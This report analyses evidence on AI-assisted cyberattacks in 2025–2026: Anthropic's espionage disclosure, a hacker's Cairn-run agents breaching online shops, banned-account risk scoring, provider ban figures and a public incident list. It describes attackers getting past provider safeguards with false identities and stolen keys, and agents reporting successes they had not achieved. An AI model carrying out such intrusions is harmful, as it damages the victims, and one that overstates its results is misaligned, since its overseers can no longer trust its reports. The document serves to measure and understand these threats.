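Outside researchers complained mainly that they could not check Anthropic's account. Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise, traces of an intruder that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* that Anthropic published none. A consultant quoted by The Stack said the company gave no hint of how it identified the attackers. The analyst Jeremy Kirk told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that the 13-page document had none of the usual parts of a threat report. Kirk wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets.

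Anthropic said in its report that it had shared information with affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received details that the public did not. This partly answers the criticism, but outsiders still cannot verify the number of victims or the 80–90% estimate.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure a "marketing stunt", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that it helped people who wanted to use regulation for their own advantage. An AI company does have an incentive to make its models sound powerful, which is a good reason to want outside evidence but doesn't make the account false.

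Other critics doubted that the models could have done the work. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get what they wanted from a model 90% of the time when other people couldn't, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The attackers' false identity explains at least part of the difference. Beaumont tried to replicate the attack and concluded that it was not worth panicking over. But according to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier that year, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Kirk also accepted that automation would let attackers work on a larger scale.

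The results from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges are compatible with both sides. No public model of 2025 could finish the simulated company attack alone, but the spies had people to check the model's work and redirect it. They also needed it to succeed at only a few of 30 organisations, some of which may have had weaker defences than the range.

### The attack on online shops

*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, Reuters, 19 October 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, mostly shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions to them were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. The agents appeared to run on both models from the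 Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, so no single provider could have seen the whole campaign.

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, found the campaign because the hacker had left its control panels open to anyone on the internet. The panels belonged to Cairn, a free, open-source program that coordinates AI agents and has legitimate uses. The search, described in *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026), began after another firm, Gambit Security, reported finding Cairn on a server it had recovered from a different group of criminals. Within days, Fagerland had found more than 20 open panels that looked malicious. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to this hacker or group. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three groups misusing the program.

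The panels listed failed attempts as well as successful ones, so we can calculate a success rate, which is rarely possible. Fagerland and Reuters could also watch the attacks as they happened, so the evidence does not come from a company that sells AI models.

However, the count of more than 100 seems to rest largely on the agents' own records, and in 2025 Claude had claimed successes that it had not achieved. NorForge checked some cases directly. In one, according to the Taiwanese news report *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* (林 [Lin], 2026), the intruder's hidden page on a large hardware supplier's website was still working. The same report notes that some projects ended once the agents had confirmed a weakness, while others aimed for lasting access. Counting both as breaches would make the total too high.

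Few of the victims have confirmed anything. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters that it had dealt with the incident and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's site. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that the hacker had compromised them, and the other companies in the records did not reply.

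Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems in order to make money from it later. Where the hacker had secured that access, the owner had lost control of part of a system, which is a breach in the ordinary sense, but most of the 100 cases would not yet meet Verizon's stricter definition.

### The cost of a breach

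Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens. The rest is simple arithmetic:

- success rate: 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8%
- cost per attempt: $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4
- cost per breach: $5,000 / 100 = $50

The cost per breach is also the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so the $50 includes the model fees for about eleven failures for each success. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge estimated a cost of about $5 per project and a success rate of about 10%, which again gives $50. Both calculations use the same firm's estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents had used, and it warned that different groups had different standards for calling a project complete.

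The next table shows how the result changes under less favourable assumptions, which are invented.

| Assumption | Total cost | Breaches | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | $5,000 | 100 | $50 |
| Model fees were twice the estimate | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Half the recorded successes were false | $5,000 | 50 | $100 |
| Both of these | $10,000 | 50 | $200 |
| Both, plus 100 hours of the hacker's time at $50 an hour | $15,000 | 50 | $300 |

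The largest omission from the published figure is the hacker's time. Someone had to rent servers, get the agents working and draw up a list of targets, and nobody knows how many earlier versions failed. According to the agents' instructions in a typical project, the sites were real shops with plenty of visitors, and an automated check had already confirmed that they accepted orders. The $4 per attempt therefore excludes this screening, and the 1,200 sites are only those that passed it. Selling the access or using it to steal would add further costs.

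The hacker may also have paid less than $5,000. Fagerland estimated the value of the tokens the agents consumed, but criminals do not always pay for the AI services they use. In another case, described below, the attackers were trying to take over other people's AI services to get computing capacity cheaply.

Even after all these corrections, the cost is low, because $300 is small compared with what a company would probably spend investigating and repairing a compromised site. But the figure does not show how much AI has reduced the cost of hacking, because there is no comparable figure for a human hacker attacking the same shops. Automated tools that try known weaknesses on thousands of sites existed long before AI agents, and they may cost even less per success on badly protected sites.

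### Scale and human involvement

If the 23-hour figure for successful attempts also held for failed ones, the 1,200 attempts would take 27,600 hours in total. To finish in three weeks, the hacker would have needed to run about 55 at a time. A person working at the agents' speed would need about 13 years of 40-hour weeks. Many failures probably ended sooner, so these numbers are likely too high, but one person could hardly have done the same work by hand in three weeks.

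Frequent approvals would have made this scale difficult. In one of Anthropic's examples from 2025, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the agent's findings before allowing it to break in. At that rate, reviews would take one to five hours for 30 targets and 40 to 200 hours for 1,200 sites, plus time for later approvals. Fagerland had expected hacking agents to need some supervision but concluded from the panels that they no longer did.

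Better models probably account for part of the change, as the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest. Agents that can finish a long attack and report its results accurately need less checking.

The attackers' aims could also explain much of the difference. A spy wants information from particular organisations and has a lot to lose if one of them notices, so it makes sense to have a person approve each risky step. To someone robbing shops, the targets are interchangeable. If an agent attracts attention, invents a result or gives up, the hacker loses about $4 and moves on to the next site. Such an attacker might also have left agents unsupervised in 2025 and accepted a lower success rate. An analyst would need to compare attackers with the same aim in both years to separate the two explanations.

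The success rates don't show which agents were better either. If "a handful" means four to six organisations, the spies, who used the older agents, succeeded at 13–20% of their targets, compared with 8% for the shop hacker. But the spies had human help and probably spent far more effort on each target, and the two sets of targets had little in common.

Researchers also disagree about how skilled the agents are. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, was impressed by some of the intrusions and said they were beyond the ability of an amateur who relies on other people's tools. TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, studied a different set of attacks that autumn and concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but on a much larger scale. Both could be right, since in over a thousand attempts, most of the successes could come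 from neglected sites while a few require real ingenuity.

### Other cases from 2026

Several more campaigns became public between these two and shortly after the second. They show how much the numbers depend on which cases investigators happen to find.

*Hackers used AI to breach 600 firewalls in weeks, Amazon says* (The Star, February 2026) reported that a small group, or possibly one person, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks. A firewall is a device that controls traffic into a network, and one organisation may own several. The intruders exploited weak protection, and AI mainly made them faster.

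In July, a Chinese-speaking attacker's agent scanned more than 460 targets, and the attacker breached at least three organisations. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports that the operation came to light only because the agent accidentally exposed its workspace. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that the agent searched for weaknesses and launched attacks by itself, but that the confirmed successes came from manual work, so the breaches should not be attributed to the agent.

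Satter mentions two reports by Gambit Security. In August, the firm described extortionists who had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. In September, it described a campaign driven by AI agents that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. In November, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported that another group of Chinese-speaking attackers had used Cairn to gain access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations.

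| Month of report | Targets tried | Broken into | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | 13–20%, if four to six |
| February 2026 | – | More than 600 firewalls | – |
| July 2026 | More than 460 targets | At least 3 organisations | 0.7% |
| August 2026 | – | 7 organisations | – |
| September 2026 | – | 25 companies | – |
| October 2026 | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies | 8% |
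| November 2026 | At least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | Up to 53% |

The number of victims rises steeply between the first row and the October 2026 row, but falls if the comparison starts in February. The success rates range from under 1% to about half, largely because a "target" can be anything from an address that an agent scanned once to an organisation that it attacked for days. Gambit's two cases and the shop campaign form a rising series from August to October, and Satter notes that South Korea and Japan also had a run of well-publicised attacks attributed to criminals with AI. But three cases in three months are too few to establish a growth rate, particularly when one discovery led to the next.

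The attacks on Japan also show how loosely people use the word "AI" in such reports. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three operations that TrendAI reconstructed from servers the attackers had left exposed. In the first, over a short period in October 2026, a platform divided the work among 44 agents. It tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. The article does not give the number of organisations breached.

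People led the other two operations. In one, which lasted 24 days in August and September, the attackers used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. They stole land records, business records and email data, and also looked for AI services to exploit. In the other, an experienced hacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October and apparently used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI found no sign that the same people were behind all three operations. A list of AI-assisted attacks could include all three, but only the first of the three was close to autonomous.

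### How investigators find such campaigns

Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the attackers used its model, which ran on Anthropic's servers. Most of the later cases came to light because the attackers were careless. The shop hacker left control panels open, the three groups attacking Japan exposed their servers, and the agent in the July case revealed its own files. A novice who broke into 14 organisations with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex left behind a working directory whose logs revealed the attacker's identity and location, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

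These methods find different kinds of attacker. Anthropic's monitoring caught a disciplined state group, while a search for open control panels finds people who forget to set a password. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the panels and assumes that state groups know how to secure them. The known cases from autumn 2026 therefore probably overrepresent careless criminals relative to competent ones, and may make unskilled people with AI seem a larger part of the problem than they are.

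The number of known campaigns also depends on how hard people look for them. Suppose that 200 criminal groups were running such agents in both August and October, that a tenth of them left their panels open, and that nobody searched for open panels until September. Known cases would jump from almost none to 20 even though the number of attackers hadn't changed. These figures are invented, but Fagerland began searching only after Gambit's September report, and new malicious panels soon turned up. Some of them had only just come online, which suggests that use of Cairn was really growing, though a hacker who moves to a new server also creates a new panel.

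Repeating the same search every month would indicate growth better than collecting whichever campaigns reach the news, because it would count panels the same way each time and the failed projects would provide a denominator. But if criminals read Fagerland's article and start setting passwords, the number of open panels will fall even while the attacks continue.

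## The 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity

Attackers' requests to an AI model pass through the computers of the company that runs it, so the company can examine them without waiting for an attacker to leave a server open. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six. Part of the rise may come from changes in how Anthropic finds such accounts, but few other published figures compare attackers' use of AI over time.

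### How the study chose and scored accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not all the accounts banned for hacking, or a random sample of them. The study probably leaves out many accounts that Anthropic banned after a few suspicious requests.

The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. The American non-profit MITRE maintains this catalogue so that investigators at different organisations can describe attacks in the same terms. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. The accounts' activity covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, or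 about 17 per account.

Each account then received a score out of 100:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat part covers how clearly the person intends harm, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" has an unusual meaning here, which is how far the model could help with the requested harm, and it scores higher when tools let the model act by itself. Impact covers the actual or potential consequences.

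Traditional risk formulas multiply these three quantities, so a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to notice dangerous users before anyone gets hurt. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent produces working malware, but Anthropic knows of no victim. With invented scores of 30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, the account would still total 55. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry Anthropic and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

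### The rise between the two halves of the year

Almost all the accounts rated medium risk or higher were rated medium. Munera reports in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in a slightly earlier version of the data had a high or critical score. The change was therefore mostly from low to medium risk.

A fairly small change in the average score can move many accounts across such a line. If the scores in each half-year followed a bell curve with the same spread, a rise from 33.5% to 56.1% in the share above the line would mean the average went up by about 0.58 standard deviations. With an invented standard deviation of 10 points, that would be about 6 points out of 100.

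The study also concludes that more people are using AI for hacking, but a rise in the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk doesn't establish this. If 520 of the accounts had come from the first half-year and 312 from the second, about 175 in each half would have posed that much risk.

The accounts' activities also changed in ways consistent with rising risk. Requests to develop attack tools fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%, while searches for accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%. The last two activities imply that the attacker has already broken in. These changes are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, and much else stayed the same. For example, the median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Across the year, 560 accounts used Claude to write malware, but only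 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If detectors get better at recognising activity inside a victim's network, they will find more high-scoring accounts even if attackers behave as before. Better models could also have raised the scores, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do. A move to more autonomous tools is a less likely explanation. Although about 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, risk profiles were much the same for people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools.

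### Skill as a guide to danger

Among these accounts, technical skill was a weak sign of how dangerous an attacker was, although investigators have traditionally used it to judge this. Claude graded each person's skill from their requests and use of tools, and the grade had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. Skill therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

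The stage of the attack was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which gives such activities more weight.

The 2025 espionage campaign scored the full 100 points. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many, and some low-risk accounts had used more. The campaign scored higher because its operators had automated more of the attack.

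The weak correlation applies only to people Anthropic caught. Skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection, and if the most skilled and dangerous ones are missing from the data, skill will look less important than it is. Claude could also judge skill only from what people showed it, so an expert who delegates routine work may look like a beginner. The study is good evidence that an unskilled person can get substantial help from a model, but weaker evidence that skill no longer matters.

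### What Verizon took from the data

Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the data for Verizon's yearly study of breaches. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median attacker had sought AI help with 15 techniques, and some with 40 or 50. To check how new the techniques were, Verizon counted the known malicious programs that already used each one, and the median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved a technique found in one known program or none.

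Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. It added that this assessment might already be out of date, as CGTN (2026) reported in May. The data predate Claude Mythos Preview, and most of the people they cover could not have used anything as capable.

The test for novelty can also miss new methods, because researchers can match activity only to techniques already in the catalogue. All 13,873 observations in the full study fitted an existing entry, but Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack. A new combination of old techniques would therefore not be recorded as new in Verizon's figures.

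Even if Verizon is right about novelty, AI-assisted attacks could still be accelerating, because an attacker could use an old method against ten times as many victims. The data from Claude also can't be used to determine how many of Verizon's 22,000 breaches involved AI, because Verizon's breach records and Anthropic's accounts are separate collections.

### Later threat reports

Anthropic also publishes case studies of misuse. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that range from hacking to biological misuse. It came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

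The hacking cases include a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, and several criminal groups suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. CyberScoop also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to exploit vulnerabilities. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

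In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic writes that the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. This spread from one state-backed group to lone criminals is a real change. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical. It is more likely to select an attack run by agents than one in which somebody asked for help with a script, so the proportion of autonomous cases in the report can't be used to estimate the proportion among all attacks.

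Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and the attackers in these cases managed with weaker ones. Anthropic says safeguards greatly limit what Mythos can do for an attacker, though it may also have missed some misuse.

OpenAI's reports are no easier to turn into a trend. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* has ten case studies, two of them labelled as cyber operations. By the October 2025 edition, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That is about two a month, but the total combines hacking with scams and propaganda, and a single average can't show whether the pace was changing. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, both engaged in propaganda. It included no hacking cases because it covered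 a different topic, not because hacking with ChatGPT had stopped. Google's 2025 discovery of malicious programs that call on a language model likewise revealed a new kind of misuse but didn't provide a count.

### What providers can and cannot see

AI providers' telemetry, the activity records from their own systems, can include users' requests to the model. A provider can see someone plan an attack, fail to get the software working and give up. It can also see which steps the person left to the model. Most of the 560 people who wrote malware with Claude might never have appeared in any other source, particularly if they never used the malware.

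However, the provider can't always tell who is making the requests. One criminal in the September report used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and such activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. One attacker can also open many accounts, and a group can share one, so the number of banned accounts is not the number of attackers.

People also switch between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Adding up the companies' figures could therefore count the same operation more than once.

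Anthropic's detection methods also change. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company can run several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of violation. Human investigators add cases from other sources, including tips from partners, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic expanded its detectors to look for the behaviour it had found in the highest-risk accounts. A repeat of the study would therefore probably find a larger share of high-risk accounts, even if attackers had not changed. Anthropic has also begun to block some requests as they arrive, which could lower that share.

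### Bans per million users

The totals for all bans show how misleading a raw count can be. Anthropic published the first of the numbers below on its Transparency Hub (February 2025), a web page of enforcement figures, and added the rest in updates in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
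| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Total bans, for any reason, fell by more than a third in early 2025 and rose almost eightfold in early 2026. Hacking probably accounts for a tiny part of them. The 2025 pages mention only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 pages also list the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in the last period, which suggests that Anthropic's enforcement changed and perhaps became less accurate.

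Anthropic's business also grew fast. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion at a funding round the following spring. Revenue is a poor measure of user numbers, since existing customers may spend more, but a fivefold rise suggests that much of the increase in bans could come from the company's growth.

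Dividing bans by users would remove much of this effect. The invented example below shows three possible outcomes for the second of two half-years, when the number of users is triple that of the first.

| Invented case | Users | Bans for hacking | Bans per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 10 million | 400 | 40 |
| Second half-year, less misuse per user | 30 million | 900 | 30 |
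| Second half-year, same misuse per user | 30 million | 1,200 | 40 |
| Second half-year, more misuse per user | 30 million | 1,800 | 60 |

Bans at least double in all three cases, but the rate falls in one, stays level in another and rises in the third. The total still matters because victims are worse off with 1,200 attackers than with 400, even if the rate is the same. But if the extra 800 had switched from a rival's model, the number of people using AI to attack would not have changed, and we can't tell from one company's total whether attackers are new or have switched.

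The rate does not solve the problem of changing detectors, because

bans per million users = malicious users per million × share caught

If 100 users in every million are malicious and the company catches 40% of them, it bans 40 per million. If its detectors improve and catch 60%, it bans 60 per million, the same as in the last row of the table, even though users' behavior hasn't changed. To correct for this, a provider could run one unchanged detector on random samples of accounts from both periods.

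Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many accounts it bans for hacking per million users. Anthropic's Transparency Hub doesn't break down bans by reason or give the number of users. Outside estimates of user numbers are little help. Panto's *Anthropic AI Statistics* (2026), a software company's blog post, cites a tracker that estimated that the Claude app had 12.48 million monthly users in February 2026. Dividing 11.4 million bans by that number would give more than 900,000 bans per million users, so the two figures must cover very different sets of accounts.

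Even a well-constructed rate would miss attackers who moved to open-weight models, which lag closed models by some months. If the number of people using AI for hacking rose from 1,000 to 1,500 while the share using closed models fell from 90% to 50%, the providers of closed models would see a drop from 900 to 750. It is unclear how many attackers have moved. OpenAI's June report notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations favours open-weight models run locally, but the propagandists OpenAI had just banned were using ChatGPT.

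## A public list of 289 reported AI-assisted attacks

An AI provider's figures leave out attackers who use another company's model or run an open-weight model privately. A list that draws on everybody's published reports avoids this limit. Daniel Miessler, who writes the security and AI newsletter Unsupervised Learning, announced one called *AI Hacking Incidents* in November 2026. On 17 November, it had 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026. The yearly increases are growing, and AI does more of the work in the newer attacks. But the list only includes attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about.

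### What goes on the list

Miessler adds an attack if a published report from an AI company, a security firm, officials or journalists states or credibly suggests that the attackers used AI. Each operation gets one entry, however many victims it had. A campaign like the one against more than 100 online shops would count once, as does a failed attempt in 2024 to deceive the password-management company LastPass with a fake of its chief executive's voice.

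Miessler gives each entry an evidence grade, which rates how well the reports support the use of AI.

| Grade | What it requires | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence, such as the provider's records or malware that calls a language model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible firm or agency infers the use of AI from what the attackers left behind, such as code that looks machine-written | 110 |
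| Suspected | The use of AI is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own boast | 33 |

The grade does not show whether the attack succeeded, and "confirmed" does not mean that a second party has checked the evidence. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign would meet the definition, although outsiders could not examine the company's records. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the remaining 31 have only an incident database as their source.

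The list also sorts the attacks into three levels of AI involvement. AI assisted a human in 197 attacks, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last two levels make up the 92 attacks in which AI "did attack work". Google presumably uses a stricter definition of full automation than the list does. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's description of a case that became public on 16 November, and a day later Miessler's list had 25 attacks in its most autonomous class.

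### Three years of growth

The 177 entries by 17 November, the 321st day of the year, correspond to about 201 for the whole of 2026 (177 × 365/321).

| Year | Entries | Increase | Growth | AI did attack work | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | – | – | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 22 | 5.4-fold | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 53 | 3.0-fold | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | – | – | 79 | 45% |
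| 2026, annualised | 201 | 121 | 2.5-fold | 90 | 45% |

The yearly increase in reported attacks grows from 22 to 53 to about 121, so they are accelerating in the first meaning, but not in the second, because the growth rate falls. The list includes only AI-assisted attacks, so it can't show whether AI is involved in a rising share of all attacks, which is the third meaning. The 45% in the last column is the share of AI-assisted attacks in which AI did more than assist.

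The fall in the growth rate is uncertain. The 5.4-fold rise in 2024 starts from only five cases, and would be 2.7-fold if Miessler had missed another five in 2023. The later fall, from 3.0-fold growth in 2025 to 2.5-fold in 2026, is just as uncertain. Five more entries for 2024 would make growth 2.5-fold in both years. Growth in 2026 would also match growth in 2025 if the list eventually had 237 entries for 2026, 60 more than it had in mid-November. At the year's average pace, the remaining six weeks would add about 24, and late disclosures could add others.

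The change in what AI does in these attacks is clearer. Entries in which AI only assisted a person rose from 5 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 67 in 2025 and an annualised 111 or so in 2026. The yearly increases were 22, 40 and 44, so this count has lately grown by a nearly constant amount. Entries in which AI did attack work rose from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and an annualised 90 in 2026. They account for about 77 of the list's annualised increase of 121 entries from 2025 to 2026, or nearly two thirds. One would expect this pattern if models had become able to carry out long attacks, as they did on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges over the same period.

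An analyst who knew which model the attackers used in each case could check whether attacks of a certain kind began soon after the release of a model that could perform them, but only 119 entries name the model.

Weaker evidence does not seem to explain the growth. If Miessler had filled the later years with doubtful cases, the share of confirmed ones should have fallen. In the list, 14 of the 27 attacks from 2024 are graded as confirmed (52%), as are 131 of the 257 from 2025 and 2026 combined (51%).

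### Counting without deepfakes

The list includes frauds in which nobody broke into a computer. In one, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent money after a video call with imitations of colleagues. Judging by the entries' names, all five cases from 2023 and ten of the 27 from 2024 involve a faked face or voice.

Removing these leaves no attacks for 2023 and 17 for 2024. Removing them all is slightly too strict, because a cloned voice helped intruders get into the systems of the software company Retool in August 2023. But the list's 2023 entries are clearly almost all deepfakes, so the 5.4-fold growth in 2024 is a poor measure of hacking.

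Recounting the later years would require going through the entries one by one, but a rough estimate is possible. It assumes that none of the attacks in which AI did attack work were deepfake frauds, and that deepfakes made up 37% of the other entries, as in 2024. Without deepfakes, the list would have about 55 attacks for 2025 and an annualised 160 for 2026. Growth would be 3.2-fold in 2025 and 2.9-fold in 2026, much as before.

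The assumed share could easily be too low. Six of the 14 entries for January and February 2025 involve AI-made faces, voices or pictures. MIT researchers who classify the reports in the AI Incident Database found that fraud and similar manipulation made up a larger proportion every year from 2021 to 2025. If deepfakes were half of the assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026, growth would go from 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold, and the remaining attacks would be accelerating in the second sense. Removing moderately more frauds would therefore reverse the answer.

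### Hindsight and publicity

Miessler compiled the list retrospectively. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), which announces the list, describes building it "over the last few weeks", together with an index of open-source programs for running hacking agents. A search in autumn 2026 will probably find reports from that autumn more easily than reports from 2023, because few writers in 2023 used terms such as "AI-assisted attack" and some of the pages from that year may have disappeared.

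This would make the growth look too steep. Suppose Miessler found half of the relevant reports about 2024 but 90% of those about 2026. The full numbers would then be 54 and about 224, a fourfold rise in two years instead of the more than sevenfold rise on the list. New additions also seem to favour the current year. The announcement gives a total of 286, and the three entries added since then are all from 2026.

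Delays in disclosure have the opposite effect. Anthropic took two months to publish its account of the espionage campaign, and its September 2026 report covered operations going back to December 2025. Many attacks from the second half of 2026 have probably not become public yet, while those from 2024 have had two years to do so.

Individual publications can also produce clusters of entries. Eight of the 27 entries for 2024 are groups that used ChatGPT. Five are dated to February and three to October, the months in which OpenAI published accounts of such groups. If OpenAI had waited until January 2025 to publish the October cases, and Miessler had dated them to that month, 2024 would have had 24 entries and 2025 would have had 83. The increase from 2024 to 2025 would then have been 3.5-fold instead of 3.0-fold.

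Press interest was unusually high while Miessler was building the list. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, describe a "deluge" of news stories in the third week of October about serious security problems, many involving AI, and say some experts were calling the month "Black October". Some of that coverage reflected real attacks, but editors running a series of such stories will also publish cases they would have ignored a year earlier, and security firms will have more reason to mention AI when they describe an attack.

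Miessler's rule of one entry per operation does prevent a worse problem in the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents, which counts some reports about many attacks as single incidents. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) treats Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts as one incident. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* summarizes a security firm's yearly report, which the software classified as an incident because the attacks it describes did harm. The count in such a collection can therefore rise when companies publish more statistics about AI attacks, even if the number of attacks has not increased.

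Miessler acknowledges on the list's front page that the counts show "what got noticed and written up" and that attacks nobody described are missing. The index of hacking programs is a useful companion because it starts from tools publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub and records which have been used in attacks. Of 154 programs, 14 had been used in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven had links to confirmed breaches. If Miessler keeps updating both collections under fixed rules, the figures from 2027 onward will be easier to compare than those compiled in hindsight.

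### Recognising AI from its traces

An attack can be listed as AI-assisted only if someone realises that the attackers used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), based on the security firm's casework and more than 625,000 customers, explains that AI assistance is often invisible in telemetry. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security firm can prove.

One case on the list shows how easily investigators could miss an attacker's use of AI. In May 2026, Sophos found that an attacker had run about a dozen AI agents on a device inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware and tested it against commercial security products, which reduced weeks of work to days. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos found no sign that the finished malware contained or called an AI model, so a victim who examined only that malware would have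 had little reason to suspect AI use. Sophos knew about the agents because the attacker had left their workspace on a device its analysts could examine.

Without such luck, investigators have to judge by style. Jia, writing for the security firm ReliaQuest, lists signs consistent with AI-written malware, including repetitive explanatory comments, generic variable names and padding that makes the code harder to analyse. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but people write such code too, and an attacker can easily delete the comments. Criminals also copy and buy programs from one another, so an attacker whose malware was written with AI may never have used an AI model.

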